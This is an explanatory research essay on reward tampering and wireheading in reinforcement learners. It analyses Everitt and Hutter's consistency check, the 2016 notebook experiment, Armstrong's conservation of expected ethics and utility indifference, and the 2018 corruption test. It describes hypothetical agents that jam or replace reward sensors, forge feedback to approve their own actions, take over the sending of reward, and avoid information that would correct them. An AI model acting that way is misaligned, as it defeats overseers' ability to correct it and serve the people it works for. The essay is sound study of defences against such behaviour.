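Another solution is to keep the current goal and limit the agent's foresight. Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that plans as if its present reward function will never change, even though it may. They illustrate this with a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a user. The agent's reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake, but it will be corrected to reward diamonds if the agent passes the user. An agent that anticipates the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores the correction has no reason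 to avoid the user, so it receives the update and collects diamonds as intended. However, it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental changes, or to seek out the user to learn what it should collect.

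## Where can two consistent beliefs come from?

The consistency check relies on designers to make the predictive model B and the utility belief C agree in every intact state before the agent acts. In an appendix to the 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter sketch how to do this by deriving either C from B or B from C.

### Starting from the predictive model

Agents that plan with a world model already have B, so extracting the prior C(u) from it would be convenient. B's reward predictions carry no information about utility when the sensor is jammed, so Everitt and Hutter use only one or a few states that designers can trust. Designers could find such states, for example, by running or simulating the agent in situations where they are sure it hasn't altered its signal. In a trusted state, B's probabilities for reward are also probabilities for utility.

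Consistency then becomes a set of equations. For each possible reward r in a trusted state s,

B(r | s) = the sum of C(u) over every u for which u(s) = r.

Designers know the left-hand side and have to find the weights C(u). Let b be the list of B's probabilities and c the list of unknown weights. Let M be a matrix with a row for each reward and a column for each candidate utility function, containing 1 where the candidate assigns that reward to s and 0 elsewhere. The equations are then

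b = Mc.

Each further trusted state adds rows to b and M. If M is invertible, the exact solution is c = M⁻¹b. Otherwise, Everitt and Hutter use least squares, which finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between b and Mc:

c = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped.

Take the chess player with an ordinary and a perverse utility function. Suppose designers trust the lost position, where B gives a reward of −1 a probability of 2/3 and a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3. Only the ordinary function assigns −1 to a loss, and only the perverse one assigns 1, so the equations are

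- for a reward of −1: 2/3 = C(ordinary)
- for a reward of 0: 0 = 0
- for a reward of 1: 1/3 = C(perverse).

One trusted state is enough to recover the whole prior, but the neutral position would not work because both functions give it the value 0. That leaves only the equation 1 = C(ordinary) + C(perverse), which any split satisfies, so MᵀM has no inverse and the formula gives no answer.

Software can hide this problem by giving a single solution when several fit equally well. The code for Everitt and Hutter's experiment uses a solver from NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, that returns the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Given only the neutral position, it would return weights of 1/2 and 1/2. In a lost position with a working sensor, C would then assign probability 1/2 to a reward of 1, while B would assign it 1/3, so the check would reject an action that leaves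 the sensor alone.

Everitt and Hutter say that designers need at least as many trusted states as the number of candidates divided by the number of rewards. With 100 candidates and three rewards, that is 34 states. The real minimum is higher, at 50 states, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so every state after the first adds at most two new equations.

The method therefore depends on a short list of candidates. If designers allowed every way of assigning three values to ten chess positions, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidates, and trusting all ten positions would provide at most 21 independent equations. A few trusted states can determine the agent's beliefs about all the others only if the candidates already link the values of different states.

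The list of candidates also has to fit B. Suppose that in the trusted lost position, B gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to rewards of −1, 0 and 1. Neither candidate can produce a reward of 0 there, so least squares returns weights of 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. B and C then disagree about the probability of a reward of 0 in a state that the designers trusted. In other cases the formula can return a negative weight, because it doesn't require the weights to be probabilities. Everitt and Hutter leave open what to do when no prior fits B exactly, and whether the method extends to infinite sets of candidates.

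Designers could also start from an action they trust, such as doing nothing. They would have to identify every state the action could lead to and use all of them in the equations.

Later work makes trusted data an explicit assumption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, assume a set of safe states, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab, because an agent can't tell from reward data alone which states have uncorrupted rewards. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, start their agent with experience that contains no tampering or other exploitation of the reward. To collect it in small grid worlds, they remove the means of exploiting the reward, such as a switch that raises the observed reward for rocks, and let the agent practise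 there. In simulated robot-control tasks, they collect it by having the agent move at random, since random movement is unlikely to trigger the faults they built into the reward.

### Starting from the utility belief

The second construction begins with a prior C(u) that designers choose and builds B's reward predictions from it. For this they need a distortion model, B(r | s, i), which gives the probability of observing reward r in state s when the principal emits inner reward i. The predictions are

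B(r | s) = the sum over every i of C(i | s) × B(r | s, i).

The earlier table of four sensor settings in the lost position used this formula. Everitt and Hutter prove that the consistency assumption holds if the distortion model correctly leaves reward unchanged in every intact state (Lemma 20). In such a state, B(r | s, i) is 1 when i equals r and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore reduces to C(r | s), so B and C agree exactly and designers don't have to solve equations or accept an imperfect fit.

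However, designers now have to supply each state's delusion function, which the consistency check was meant to make unnecessary. Everitt and Hutter call this requirement unrealistic and fear that a proper distortion model will be too hard to define in most contexts.

They also point out that designers who had such a model could probably solve the problem directly, by making the agent maximise expected inner reward. For a single action, this equals the final formula in Theorem 14. The distortion model matters when the agent learns. Suppose the chess player loses and observes a reward of 1. If it knows that its sensor is stuck at 1, it knows that either utility function would have produced this reading, so it keeps its weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If it knows that the sensor flips signs, it infers that the judge emitted −1 and becomes certain of the ordinary function. The CP-VRL agent takes readings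 at face value, so it would become certain of the perverse function in both cases.

In a simpler setting, an agent can estimate the distortion from data. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that noise swaps one reward for another with fixed probabilities that are the same in every state. Suppose the true reward is always 1 or −1, and the agent observes the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. If it counts each observed 1 as 1.25 and each observed −1 as −1.25, it gets the right reward on average. For a true reward of 1, the average is 0.9 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 1. To estimate the error rate, the agent repeats the same action in the same state, combines the observed rewards into an estimate of the true reward, and measures how often they differ from it.

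This method fails when a sensor is jammed. The jammed sensor distorts reward only in some states, and its readings always agree with each other, so repeating them reveals no errors. Even an agent that knew about the fault couldn't correct for it, because a sensor stuck at 1 gives the same reading for every inner reward.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a similar problem, in which an evaluator's mistaken belief about what the agent did distorts human feedback. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators approved because hovering in front of the ball looked like a grasp on video. If designers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat the approval as evidence that people value grasping.

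Lang and Forré also think an exact model is unrealistic, since nobody has an explicit list of the features by which people judge behaviour. They propose requiring only that the model "cover" the true one, meaning that it can represent all the values and feedback compatible with the true model. If the feedback then leaves only one possible set of values, the covering model can replace the exact one. They suggest building it from foundation models, which are large general-purpose neural networks, but this part of their work is preliminary. Covering is a weaker requirement, but designers still have to establish that the model covers beliefs they can't observe.

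### Starting from both, or from neither

Designers could avoid having to keep two beliefs consistent by giving the agent only one. Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe an agent whose beliefs about the true reward function belong to the same probability distribution as its predictions about everything else. If this agent knows in advance that its sensor will report 1, it learns nothing from the reading, so it can't plan to mislead itself. But full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation, and designers find it convenient to build systems from separate components.

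In the 2016 appendix, Everitt and Hutter also suggest, more speculatively and without proof, that a Solomonoff prior over environments and another over utility functions might be consistent enough for their theorem to hold approximately. A Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more weight to those with shorter programs.

### The 2016 experiment

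Everitt and Hutter tested the first construction in a small simulation and published the code and its output in a notebook. The simulation's 20 states combine five inner states of the world with four sensor settings. The sensor can be intact, flip the sign of the reward, or be stuck at 3 or at −3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3. The agent chooses which state to go to, so actions and states are the same.

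The notebook numbers the states from 0 to 19. States 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 have intact sensors. Each is followed by three states with the same inner state but a faulty sensor, which flips the sign in the first, always reads 3 in the second and always reads −3 in the third. The agent considers ten candidate utility functions. Each calculates a value from x, the state's number minus 10, and rounds it to the nearest possible reward. Simpler functions get more weight. The table shows each candidate's weight and the values it gives to states 4 and 8, the two trusted states.

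| Utility function before rounding | Weight | Value of state 4 | Value of state 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.341 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.5x | 0.114 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5x | 0.085 | −3 | −1 |
| −2.5 sin(x − 2.5) | 0.068 | 2 | −2 |
| 2.5 sin(x + 2.5) | 0.057 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5x − 2.5 sin(x − 2.5) | 0.049 | 3 | −1 |
| −0.5x + 2.5 sin(x + 2.5) | 0.043 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5x − 2.5 sin(x − 2.5) | 0.038 | −1 | −3 |
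| 0.5x + 2.5 sin(x + 2.5) | 0.034 | −2 | 0 |

State 4 alone determines six of the weights, because six candidates each assign it a unique value. The remaining four all assign it 3, so state 4 determines only their combined weight, 0.376. State 8 determines their individual weights, because they assign it four different values, 3, 1, −1 and 2. Two other candidates also assign state 8 a value of 1 or −1, but state 4 has already determined their weights.

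The CP-VRL agent recovered all ten weights from B with a largest error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is no more than rounding error. An exact solution had to exist because Everitt and Hutter had built B by the second construction, from these same weights and the known effects of the four sensor settings. The result confirms that the equations work, but a predictive model trained on experience might not match any prior over the candidates, and it would have to learn what a jammed sensor does.

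The reward maximiser chose state 2, where the sensor is stuck at 3. It expects the same reward in all five states with that sensor setting, whatever they are worth. In the notebook's three-step run, it stayed in state 2 and learned nothing, because every candidate predicts a reward of 3 there. The true utility function in that run happened to be −0.5x, under which state 2 is also worth 3, so tampering did no harm. If the true function had been 0.5x, the agent would have made the same choice, and state 2 would have been worth −3.

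The CP-VRL agent chose state 4, where the sensor is intact, and valued it at about 0.96. This is the average of the table's state 4 column, weighted by the agent's prior, as Theorem 14 requires. The notebook's check allows differences of up to 0.01, and only the five intact states pass it before the agent has observed any reward. State 17, where the sensor flips the sign, fails because the probability of a reward of 3 there is about 0.16 under B and 0.33 under C.

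In the notebook's three-step run of the CP-VRL agent, the true function was 2.5 sin(x + 2.5). The agent went to state 4 and observed a reward of 1. Only one candidate gives state 4 that value, so this observation made the agent certain of the true function. It then moved to state 16, which is intact and worth 2, and stayed there.

For this run, the notebook prints the set of CP actions as {0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 17}, which includes state 17, where the signal is corrupted. The notebook prints this set after the agent has updated its beliefs, even on the line that reports the first action. By then the agent knows that state 17 is worth 0, and flipping the sign of 0 leaves it unchanged, so B and C both give probability 1 to a reward of 0. The agent has no reason to prefer state 17, because state 16 has the same inner state but is worth 2. Their values differ because these utility functions depend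 on the state's number, which changes with the sensor setting.

If the true function had been 0.5x, the agent would have observed −3 in state 4 and identified the function at once. The sensor in state 18 is stuck at 3, which by coincidence is also that state's true utility under 0.5x, so state 18 would then pass the check. The agent would value it as highly as state 16, the best intact state, and only an arbitrary tie-break would decide between them.

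The agent in the notebook never plans ahead. At each step it picks the state with the highest immediate value, and it can reach any state from any other. So the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would give up reward now to learn something useful, or tamper now to influence what it learns later. After each reward, the code updates B using the state's actual delusion function, so the agent never has to work out whether a surprising reading came from the world or from its sensor.

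In slides from 2016, Everitt and Hutter report that the CP-VRL agent usually learns the true utility function over repeated steps but sometimes stops exploring. In the notebook's version, stopping does no harm. If state 4 gives a reward of 3, four candidate utility functions remain and the agent may never learn which is true, but it already has the highest possible reward. Any other reward there identifies the function immediately. With a less favorable set of candidates, the agent could observe a reward of 1, calculate that no other state has a higher expected value, and stay there without learning that one of them is worth 3.

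## When does the check give the wrong answer?

In the 2016 experiment, a state with a corrupted signal could pass the check once the agent had learned the true utility function. This did no harm, because the faulty sensor happened to report the correct number. But a sensor that reports wrong numbers can also pass the check, and the check can bar an action that leaves a working sensor unchanged. Both errors can occur even when the agent acts only once.

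### Replacing the sensor with noise

In the earlier example of a chess player that can lose on purpose, the player's utility belief C for the lost position assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. Suppose the player replaces its sensor with a random device that reports −1 and 1 with these same probabilities, whatever the judge emits. The player knows how the device works, so its predictive model B assigns the two rewards the same probabilities as C, and the action passes the check exactly. By Theorem 14, the action's value is −1/3, the same as losing with a working sensor.

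Everitt and Hutter don't consider this case. It goes slightly beyond their model, in which a delusion function always turns a given inner reward into the same reading, but the result follows from their definitions.

The device destroys the evidence. A working sensor would show the player which of its two utility functions is true. The device's reading has nothing to do with the judge, yet the player takes it at face value and becomes certain of one function or the other. If the ordinary function is true, the player is wrong whenever the device shows 1, which happens a third of the time. If the perverse function is true, the player is wrong two thirds of the time. By the player's own prior, the probability of ending up certain of the wrong function is

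2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

An exact match between the device and C would be a coincidence, but ordinary software could produce a close match. For example, a program might fill in missing ratings by drawing at random from past ratings, which would closely match C if C reflected the same past ratings.

Whether the check detects the noise depends on how finely the agent describes the world. If the description includes the inner workings of the device, "about to report 1" and "about to report −1" are different states. The sensor is stuck in each state, so B assigns probability 1 to a single reading and the check bars the action. If the description leaves those details out, the two states merge into one and the action passes. Designers can't tell which will happen unless they can read the agent's description of the world.

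The sign-flipping sensor passes the check in the lost position when the two utility functions have equal weight. It does even more damage, because the player always becomes certain of the wrong function.

### Does the agent have a reason to leave its signal alone?

Everitt and Hutter's defence depends on the assumption that only deliberate tampering corrupts the signal (Assumption 15, "deliberate delusion"). They argue that an agent with nothing to gain from tampering would leave its signal alone, because tampering takes effort and the agent should prefer better information.

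We can test the preference for better information by giving the player one more choice. After the lost game, it chooses between a neutral position, worth 0, and another loss, worth −1 under the ordinary function and 1 under the perverse one. It chooses the neutral position if it has become certain of the ordinary function, and loses again if it has become certain of the perverse one. The table compares a working sensor with the random device, using weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

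| | Working sensor | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | yes | yes |
| Value of losing the first game | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Chance of certainty in the wrong function | 0 | 4/9 |
| Player's estimate of the second choice | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Actual expected value of the second choice | 1/3 | −1/9 |

With the random device, the player again chooses to lose a third of the time, and such a loss is worth −1/3 on average, which gives −1/9. It would do better to ignore the device and take the neutral position. But the player doesn't foresee this, because its updating rule treats every reading as the inner reward. It expects either sensor to inform it fully, so it has no preference between them.

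The data processing inequality, which Everitt and Hutter cite, limits how informative an altered signal is, but not how informative it seems to an agent that misreads it. It is also no argument against flipping the sign, which loses no information because anyone who knew about the flip could undo it.

The argument from effort is stronger. If swapping the sensor takes even a little effort, the player will leave it alone. But the same argument favours tampering when tampering saves effort, for example when a cleaning robot can finish sooner by driving over the cable that carries its reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018) distinguish a direct incentive to corrupt data, where the agent wants the misleading data, from an indirect one, where it prefers the same behaviour for any other reason. Theorem 14 rules out the direct incentive, but the robot's incentive is indirect. Only the check can stop the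 robot, provided that the severed cable produces readings that disagree with C.

Assumption 15 also excludes accidents. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter called the assumption "very natural", since people who use reinforcement learning normally assume that the agent receives the reward they send. A year later, Everitt and colleagues assumed instead that sensory errors and software bugs can corrupt any real reward. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

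Suppose such a robot uses the check and enters the shower to clean it, without knowing that water will affect the sensor. B predicts the usual rewards, so the action passes. The sensor then reports 1, and the robot discards every candidate utility function that gives the shower a lower value, even if those candidates had 90 per cent of the weight. C now assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 in the shower. Once B has learned to expect the same reading, the two beliefs agree, so the check finds no mismatch and lets the robot return any number of times.

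Everitt and Hutter described a similar loop in 2018, in which a reward predictor learns from an accidentally corrupted reward and then encourages the agent to repeat the accident. They saw no way to prevent it except with decoupled reward data, which gives the agent information about the reward of situations other than its current one.

### Utility functions that value a high reading

An agent can also tamper because it has come to value the corrupted signal itself. Everitt and Hutter discuss this in Appendix B of the 2016 paper. Their Example 23 is a utility function that assigns each state the number its sensor would report there:

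u(s) = d(u′(s)),

where u′ is a rule that produces the inner reward and d is the delusion function of state s. When the sensor is stuck at 1, this function gives the state a value of 1, whatever else is true of it.

Observing rewards can never rule the function out. If u′ is the true utility function, the agent observes the reward d(u′(s)), which is exactly what the function predicts, whether or not the signal is intact. By contrast, a utility function that depends only on the chess position makes a wrong prediction as soon as the sensor fails.

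Some invented weights show how this can go wrong. Suppose the chess player gives 0.90 to the ordinary function, 0.09 to the perverse one, and 0.01 to a function that assigns utility according to the sensor's reading and matches the ordinary function when the sensor works. If the player loses with a working sensor, it observes −1 and discards the perverse function. The other two now have weights of about 0.989 and 0.011. Further games with a working sensor leave this ratio at 90 to 1, because both functions predict the same reward.

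The check still bars the player from losing and jamming its sensor at 1, since B assigns a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C assigns it only 0.011. But if the sensor jams at 1 by accident during a loss, the player rules out the ordinary function and becomes certain that it should value the reading. From then on, every state with a sensor stuck at 1 passes the check and has the highest possible value. In this example, a low prior weight on functions that value the reading protects the player only until the first such accident, although Everitt and Hutter suggest that these functions may have too little weight to matter.

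*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people give the agent a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that the sending of the reward pleased them instead. No observation can refute this, so the agent has a reason to take over the process that sends the reward.

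Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to consider only utility functions that ignore the state of the sensor. They divide each state into its delusion function and an inner state x, which is everything else, including the chess position. If a utility function depends only on x, then the expected utility of an action is

V(a) = the sum over every x of B(x | a) × u(x).

This is Theorem 22, which formalizes Hibbard's argument about utility agents. The proof adds up the probabilities of all the sensor conditions that can accompany the same inner state. Utility is the same under all of them, so the sensor drops out of the formula. Corollary 24 extends the result to the CP-VRL agent, because if none of the candidate utility functions depends on the sensor, their weighted average doesn't either.

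The candidate utility functions can depend slightly on the sensor. If changing the sensor can alter a function's value by at most ε, tampering can add at most ε to an action's expected utility (Theorem 25). Everitt and Hutter suggest a way to build such functions without locating the sensor. They represent a state as a long string of zeros and ones, apply the same small scoring rule to every short stretch of the string, and add up the scores.

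Suppose the string has a million digits, the rule gives each stretch of ten digits a score between 0 and 1, and the sensor occupies 100 consecutive digits. Only 109 stretches include any part of the sensor, so tampering can add at most 109 points to a total that could reach almost a million. The agent might still tamper if it couldn't easily gain 109 points elsewhere.

This construction assumes that the agent's description of the world is laid out like the world itself, that the principal cares about all parts of the world roughly equally, and that the sensor affects only a small part of the description. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether these assumptions are plausible. If they don't hold, designers have to identify the sensor in the agent's description of a state, which the check was meant to make unnecessary. The remedy also doesn't help with noise, since the chess player that accepted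 the random device already had two candidates that ignored the sensor.

### Barring honest actions

The opposite error occurs when designers fail to satisfy the consistency assumption, so that B and C disagree even though the reward signal is intact. Everitt and Hutter don't work out the consequences of this error.

Suppose that after many games, B assigns a certain position a 0.9 probability of a reward of 1 and a 0.1 probability of a reward of −1. C, which the designers set in advance, still assigns each reward a probability of 0.5. The sensor works, but B and C differ by 0.4 for both rewards, so the check bars any move that might lead to the position. If B is accurate, the position is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a player whose only other option is a neutral position loses the full 0.8.

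If the player replaced its sensor with a fair coin at this position, B would give each reward a probability of 0.5, and the move would pass the check. A badly chosen prior can therefore make the check reject a position unless the player corrupts its signal there.

This kind of error is most likely in situations the agent knows well. Experience improves B's predictions, and each improvement moves B further from C unless C is updated with the same information. An agent that can predict its reward perfectly but is still unsure about utility fails the check wherever its candidate utility functions disagree. If they disagree about every state it can reach, the check rules out every action. Assumption 6 states that this never happens, so the definition of the CP-VRL agent doesn't specify what the agent should do in that case. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter raised the same worry about a version of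 the check for agents that act repeatedly.

### What a tolerance costs

An obvious response is to allow small differences between B and C. Everitt and Hutter leave the cost of this open, but for a single action it follows from the gain from tampering, which is the difference between the mean rewards under B and C:

gain = the sum over every r of r × (B(r | s) − C(r | s)).

Suppose the check allows a difference of 0.01 for each reward and the rewards are the whole numbers from −3 to 3, as in the notebook for the 2016 experiment. Tampering gains the most when B exceeds C by 0.01 for every positive reward and falls short by 0.01 for every negative one. The gain is then

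0.01 × (1 + 2 + 3) + 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.12.

This is 2 per cent of the distance between the lowest and highest rewards. If the agent's honest actions match exactly, a gain of this size can change its choice only when the best honest action is better than the tampering one by 0.12 or less.

The bound depends on how finely the scale divides rewards. If rewards run from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, the same tolerance allows a gain of 0.93 from tampering. In steps of 0.01, it allows a gain of 5.01 out of a possible 6. For example, C could spread its probability evenly over the 100 lowest rewards, from −3 to −2.01, and B could spread its probability evenly over the 100 highest, from 2.01 to 3. The probabilities they give to any single reward would then differ by at most 0.01.

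Designers can avoid this by limiting the total probability that would have to move to turn C into B. Moving 2 per cent of the probability from one end of the scale to the other changes the mean by 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, however many steps the scale has.

A tolerance of this size helps with rounding errors and slightly imperfect fits, but not with the position where B gives 0.9 and C gives 0.5. To accept that position, the check would have to allow a difference of 0.4 for each reward. It would then also accept a sensor stuck at 1 in any position where C gives a reward of 1 a probability of 0.6 and −1 a probability of 0.4. The mean under C is 0.2 there, so tampering would gain 0.8.

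The other relaxation that Everitt and Hutter left open would require B and C to agree only on average over the states that an action might lead to. Their Lemma 27 shows that an action's value equals its expected observed reward wherever Bayes' rule applies. If the average probabilities match, this expected reward equals the action's expected utility under the agent's current beliefs, so the agent still can't expect to gain from tampering. But the averaged condition allows more damage to the evidence. Suppose an action leads to one of two positions with equal probability, and C gives rewards of 1 and −1 equal probability in both. A sensor that always reports 1 in one position and −1 in the other would pass, and the agent would learn something false about at least one position unless both readings happened to be right. The random device would also pass, even if the agent fully described the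 device's inner workings.

The two beliefs can be close even when the observed reward is far from the true one. With the random device, B and C agree perfectly, but the observed reward can be 1 when the true utility is −1. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount, but they rejected this because all their examples violate it. In one of them, a boat-racing agent collected a high reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while it lost every race.

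### The easy and the hard problem

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem affects agents that predict what their reward system will report and try to maximize it. Designers can solve it by having the agent use its current utility function to evaluate possible futures, including those in which it hacks that function. Hibbard similarly says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his relationship with his wife now, and can foresee that addiction would make him stop valuing them.

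The hard problem arises when designers can't write down the utility function and have to define it through something in the world that the agent may be able to manipulate, such as how much a person likes a plan. Demski counts Everitt and Hutter's proposal as an attempt to solve the hard problem. Their agent evaluates states with utility functions, as the solution to the easy problem requires, but it learns those functions from a signal that it can corrupt.

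The check covers more of the hard problem than its focus on sensors suggests. Suppose the player could show the judge a fake board on which it had won, so that the judge sent a reward of 1 for a lost game. B would predict the 1 with certainty, while C, which concerns the real board, would still give it a probability of 1/3. The check would rule out the trick without any information about where the signal went wrong, as long as B predicted the judge's mistake.

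Utility functions that value the signal are harder to deal with when the signal includes a person. Demski's example is a system that learns to build bridges. It has a good model of the physical world, and it uses cases labelled by people to learn which situations in that model count as building a bridge. The hypothesis "what people labelled as building a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning. Adding examples of cheating doesn't help, because people label those too, so the same hypothesis still fits.

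This is Everitt and Hutter's Example 23 with a person in place of the sensor. Their remedy would exclude every utility function that depends on the person's state. That might work for chess, where the judge's mood doesn't affect who won. But if the task is to make people happy, and the same people provide the reward, the remedy would also exclude the true utility function.

Demski suggests asking people to judge the system's hypotheses, for instance by classifying imaginary cases in which a bridge exists but nobody is there to label it. The intended meaning and the faulty hypothesis give different answers there. But people can judge these cases only if the system can describe its world model in terms they understand, and Everitt and Hutter designed their check for agents that can't do this.

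## What is the condition for an agent that keeps learning?

An agent that acts more than once can foresee how new evidence will change what it pursues later, which can give it a reason to seek some evidence and avoid other evidence. Armstrong analysed this problem in 2015 with a puzzle called "Cake or Death", named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. As in the earlier cake example, the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions, but here one counts cakes and the other counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask which utility function is correct, and it will fully believe the answer.

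### An agent that prefers not to know

If the agent doesn't ask, a cake is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills. If it asks, it expects an even chance of baking one cake or causing three deaths. It judges each action by the belief it will hold when it acts, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks. An agent that judged its future actions by its present belief would value asking at only 1, so it wouldn't ask.

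Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will become certain that cakes are right and bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its belief stays at 0.5 and three deaths are still worth 1.5. So it kills three people without asking. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

With the numbers reversed, the agent would be too eager to ask. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5. It would sacrifice up to 1.5 units of utility to hear the answer it expects, and Armstrong warns that the sacrifice could include serious harm to people.

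In both cases, the agent's model of the world predicts the answer with certainty, but its belief about utility doesn't reflect that prediction. The chess player that planned to jam its sensor had the same mismatch between its two beliefs. Here, though, nobody has tampered with anything, and the agent is avoiding an honest answer.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy is a condition called conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

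the expected probability of u after a = the present probability of u.

Only the average has to stay the same, so the agent can still learn from an answer it doesn't foresee. The agent that foresees "cake" violates the condition because asking would move its probability for the cake function from 0.5 to 1 every time.

The condition resembles the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which roughly requires an agent that knows its future probabilities to adopt them now. Applied to the puzzle, it requires the agent to be certain of the cake function already. Asking and not asking are then both worth 1, and the agent bakes a cake either way.

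But this isn't enough, because a statement can combine values with facts. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of another, but doesn't yet know which is the easy one. It will find out before it acts. With no other information, it will make three of the easy thing, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one", listening will lead it to make one of the hard thing, which is worth 1, so it would rather not listen. If the source were about to say that the moral value is the easy one, listening would be worth 3, and the agent would put great effort into hearing it.

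Neither statement favours cakes or deaths on average. Cakes are as likely to be hard as easy, so the expected probability of the cake function stays at 0.5 and the condition holds. The probability shifts only once the facts are fixed: given that cakes are easy, hearing that the moral value is the hard one moves the probability of the cake function from 0.5 to 0.

Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact h:

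the expected probability of u after a, given h = the present probability of u, given h.

An agent that meets this condition and foresees the first statement already believes that if deaths are easy, the death function is wrong. It will make the hard thing whether or not it listens, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen. The 2016 consistency check has a similar form for a single action, because it compares the two beliefs separately in every state the action could lead to.

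According to Armstrong, an agent that satisfies the conditional equation and judges its future actions by its future beliefs never avoids free information about values, facts or mixtures of the two. It wants to learn about values only to make better decisions. If it couldn't affect the world, it would be indifferent to learning about them.

Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent. One idea was to start with rough probabilities for utility functions and facts and adjust them until the equations hold, but it is unclear whether this works in general or whether a few extreme values would distort the result. Armstrong also suspected that requiring the condition to hold for "every fact" might be too strong, and that designers might have to restrict it to certain facts.

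### Paying the agent to change its mind

Because of these doubts, Armstrong also proposed a design that doesn't assign probabilities to utility functions. The agent pursues one utility function u until it receives a signal to switch to another, v. At the switch, its utility becomes

v − (the v it expects after switching) + (the u it would have expected if the switch had failed).

Suppose the agent expects to achieve 10 according to u if it never switches to v, and 4 according to v if it does. After the switch its utility is v − 4 + 10, which it expects to equal 10. The two added terms are constants, so they don't affect its later choices, and it pursues v as if v had always been its utility. Armstrong proves that the agent gains nothing by blocking the switch or by causing it.

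A drawback of indifference is that the agent has no reason to seek out correction. Before the switch, it would also sacrifice anything it will value afterwards for a tiny gain in its current utility u. An agent that maximizes deaths today and will maximize cakes tomorrow would destroy every oven in the city if that slightly increased the number of deaths today.

### The 2018 corruption test

In 2018, Everitt and Hutter turned conservation of expected ethics into a test for agents that learn throughout their lives. Their agent has a separate reward predictor, which people train with data such as ratings, demonstrations or comparisons. Designers can add such a predictor to almost any reinforcement learner. But the agent may try to outsmart the predictor instead of doing what people want. Everitt and Hutter expect this problem to grow if the agent improves its own reasoning but not the predictor.

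Their example is an AI that manages a city's water, electricity, traffic and public funding, and learns what residents want through a web form. While trying out improvements to the form, it discovers that it can submit unlimited preferences. It soon approves all its own actions, including the act of approving them, and drowns out the residents.

The agent can foresee this result because it can simulate both the data that the predictor will receive and what the predictor will conclude from them. The corruption test uses the same foresight to rule the plan out. Let B stand for the agent's predictions, as before, and let C now stand for the predictor's belief about which reward function is the true one. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, passes if for every candidate reward function R,

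C(R | past) = the sum over every possible future of B(future | past, policy) × C(R | past, future).

The left side is the probability the predictor gives a reward function now, and the right side is the probability the agent expects it to give later. Suppose the city's predictor gives a probability of 0.1 to a reward function that approves of everything the AI does, and the AI expects its forged submissions to raise this to 0.95. The two sides differ, so the test rejects the policy.

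For one observed reward in one known state, this test gives the same verdicts as the 2016 consistency check. Each candidate utility function u predicts a single reward r there, and its average posterior is

C(u) × B(r | s) ÷ C(r | s).

This equals C(u) only if B and C give that reward the same probability. With richer data, the 2018 test is more lenient. If each rating comes with a time stamp unrelated to what people want, the agent may predict the time stamps perfectly while the predictor can't. Their predictions of the data differ, but the predictor's belief about reward doesn't change, so the policy passes.

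### What corruption is worth

Example 32 in the report shows how much an agent can gain without the test. The reward predictor is a table of courses of events and their rewards. For a given course of events, it returns the most recent reward listed, or the average reward in the whole table if there is none. People enter only true rewards, all below 1/2.

Everitt and Hutter compare two policies that lead to the same actions and observations. The first leaves the data alone. The second adds an entry at every step that gives the current course of events a reward of 1. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a constant reward of 1 is worth

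1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

The corrupting policy is worth 1 / (1 − γ), and the honest policy is worth at most half as much, 1 / (2(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9, the corrupting policy is worth 10 and the honest policy at most 5. The agent does the same things in the world under both policies, so the whole difference comes from the false entries.

Theorem 28 states when such a difference disappears. It again compares two policies that produce the same actions and observations but different data. For each possible sequence of actions and observations, the agent's value formula contains the term

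the sum over all data of B(data | actions, observations, policy) × C(R | past data, new data).

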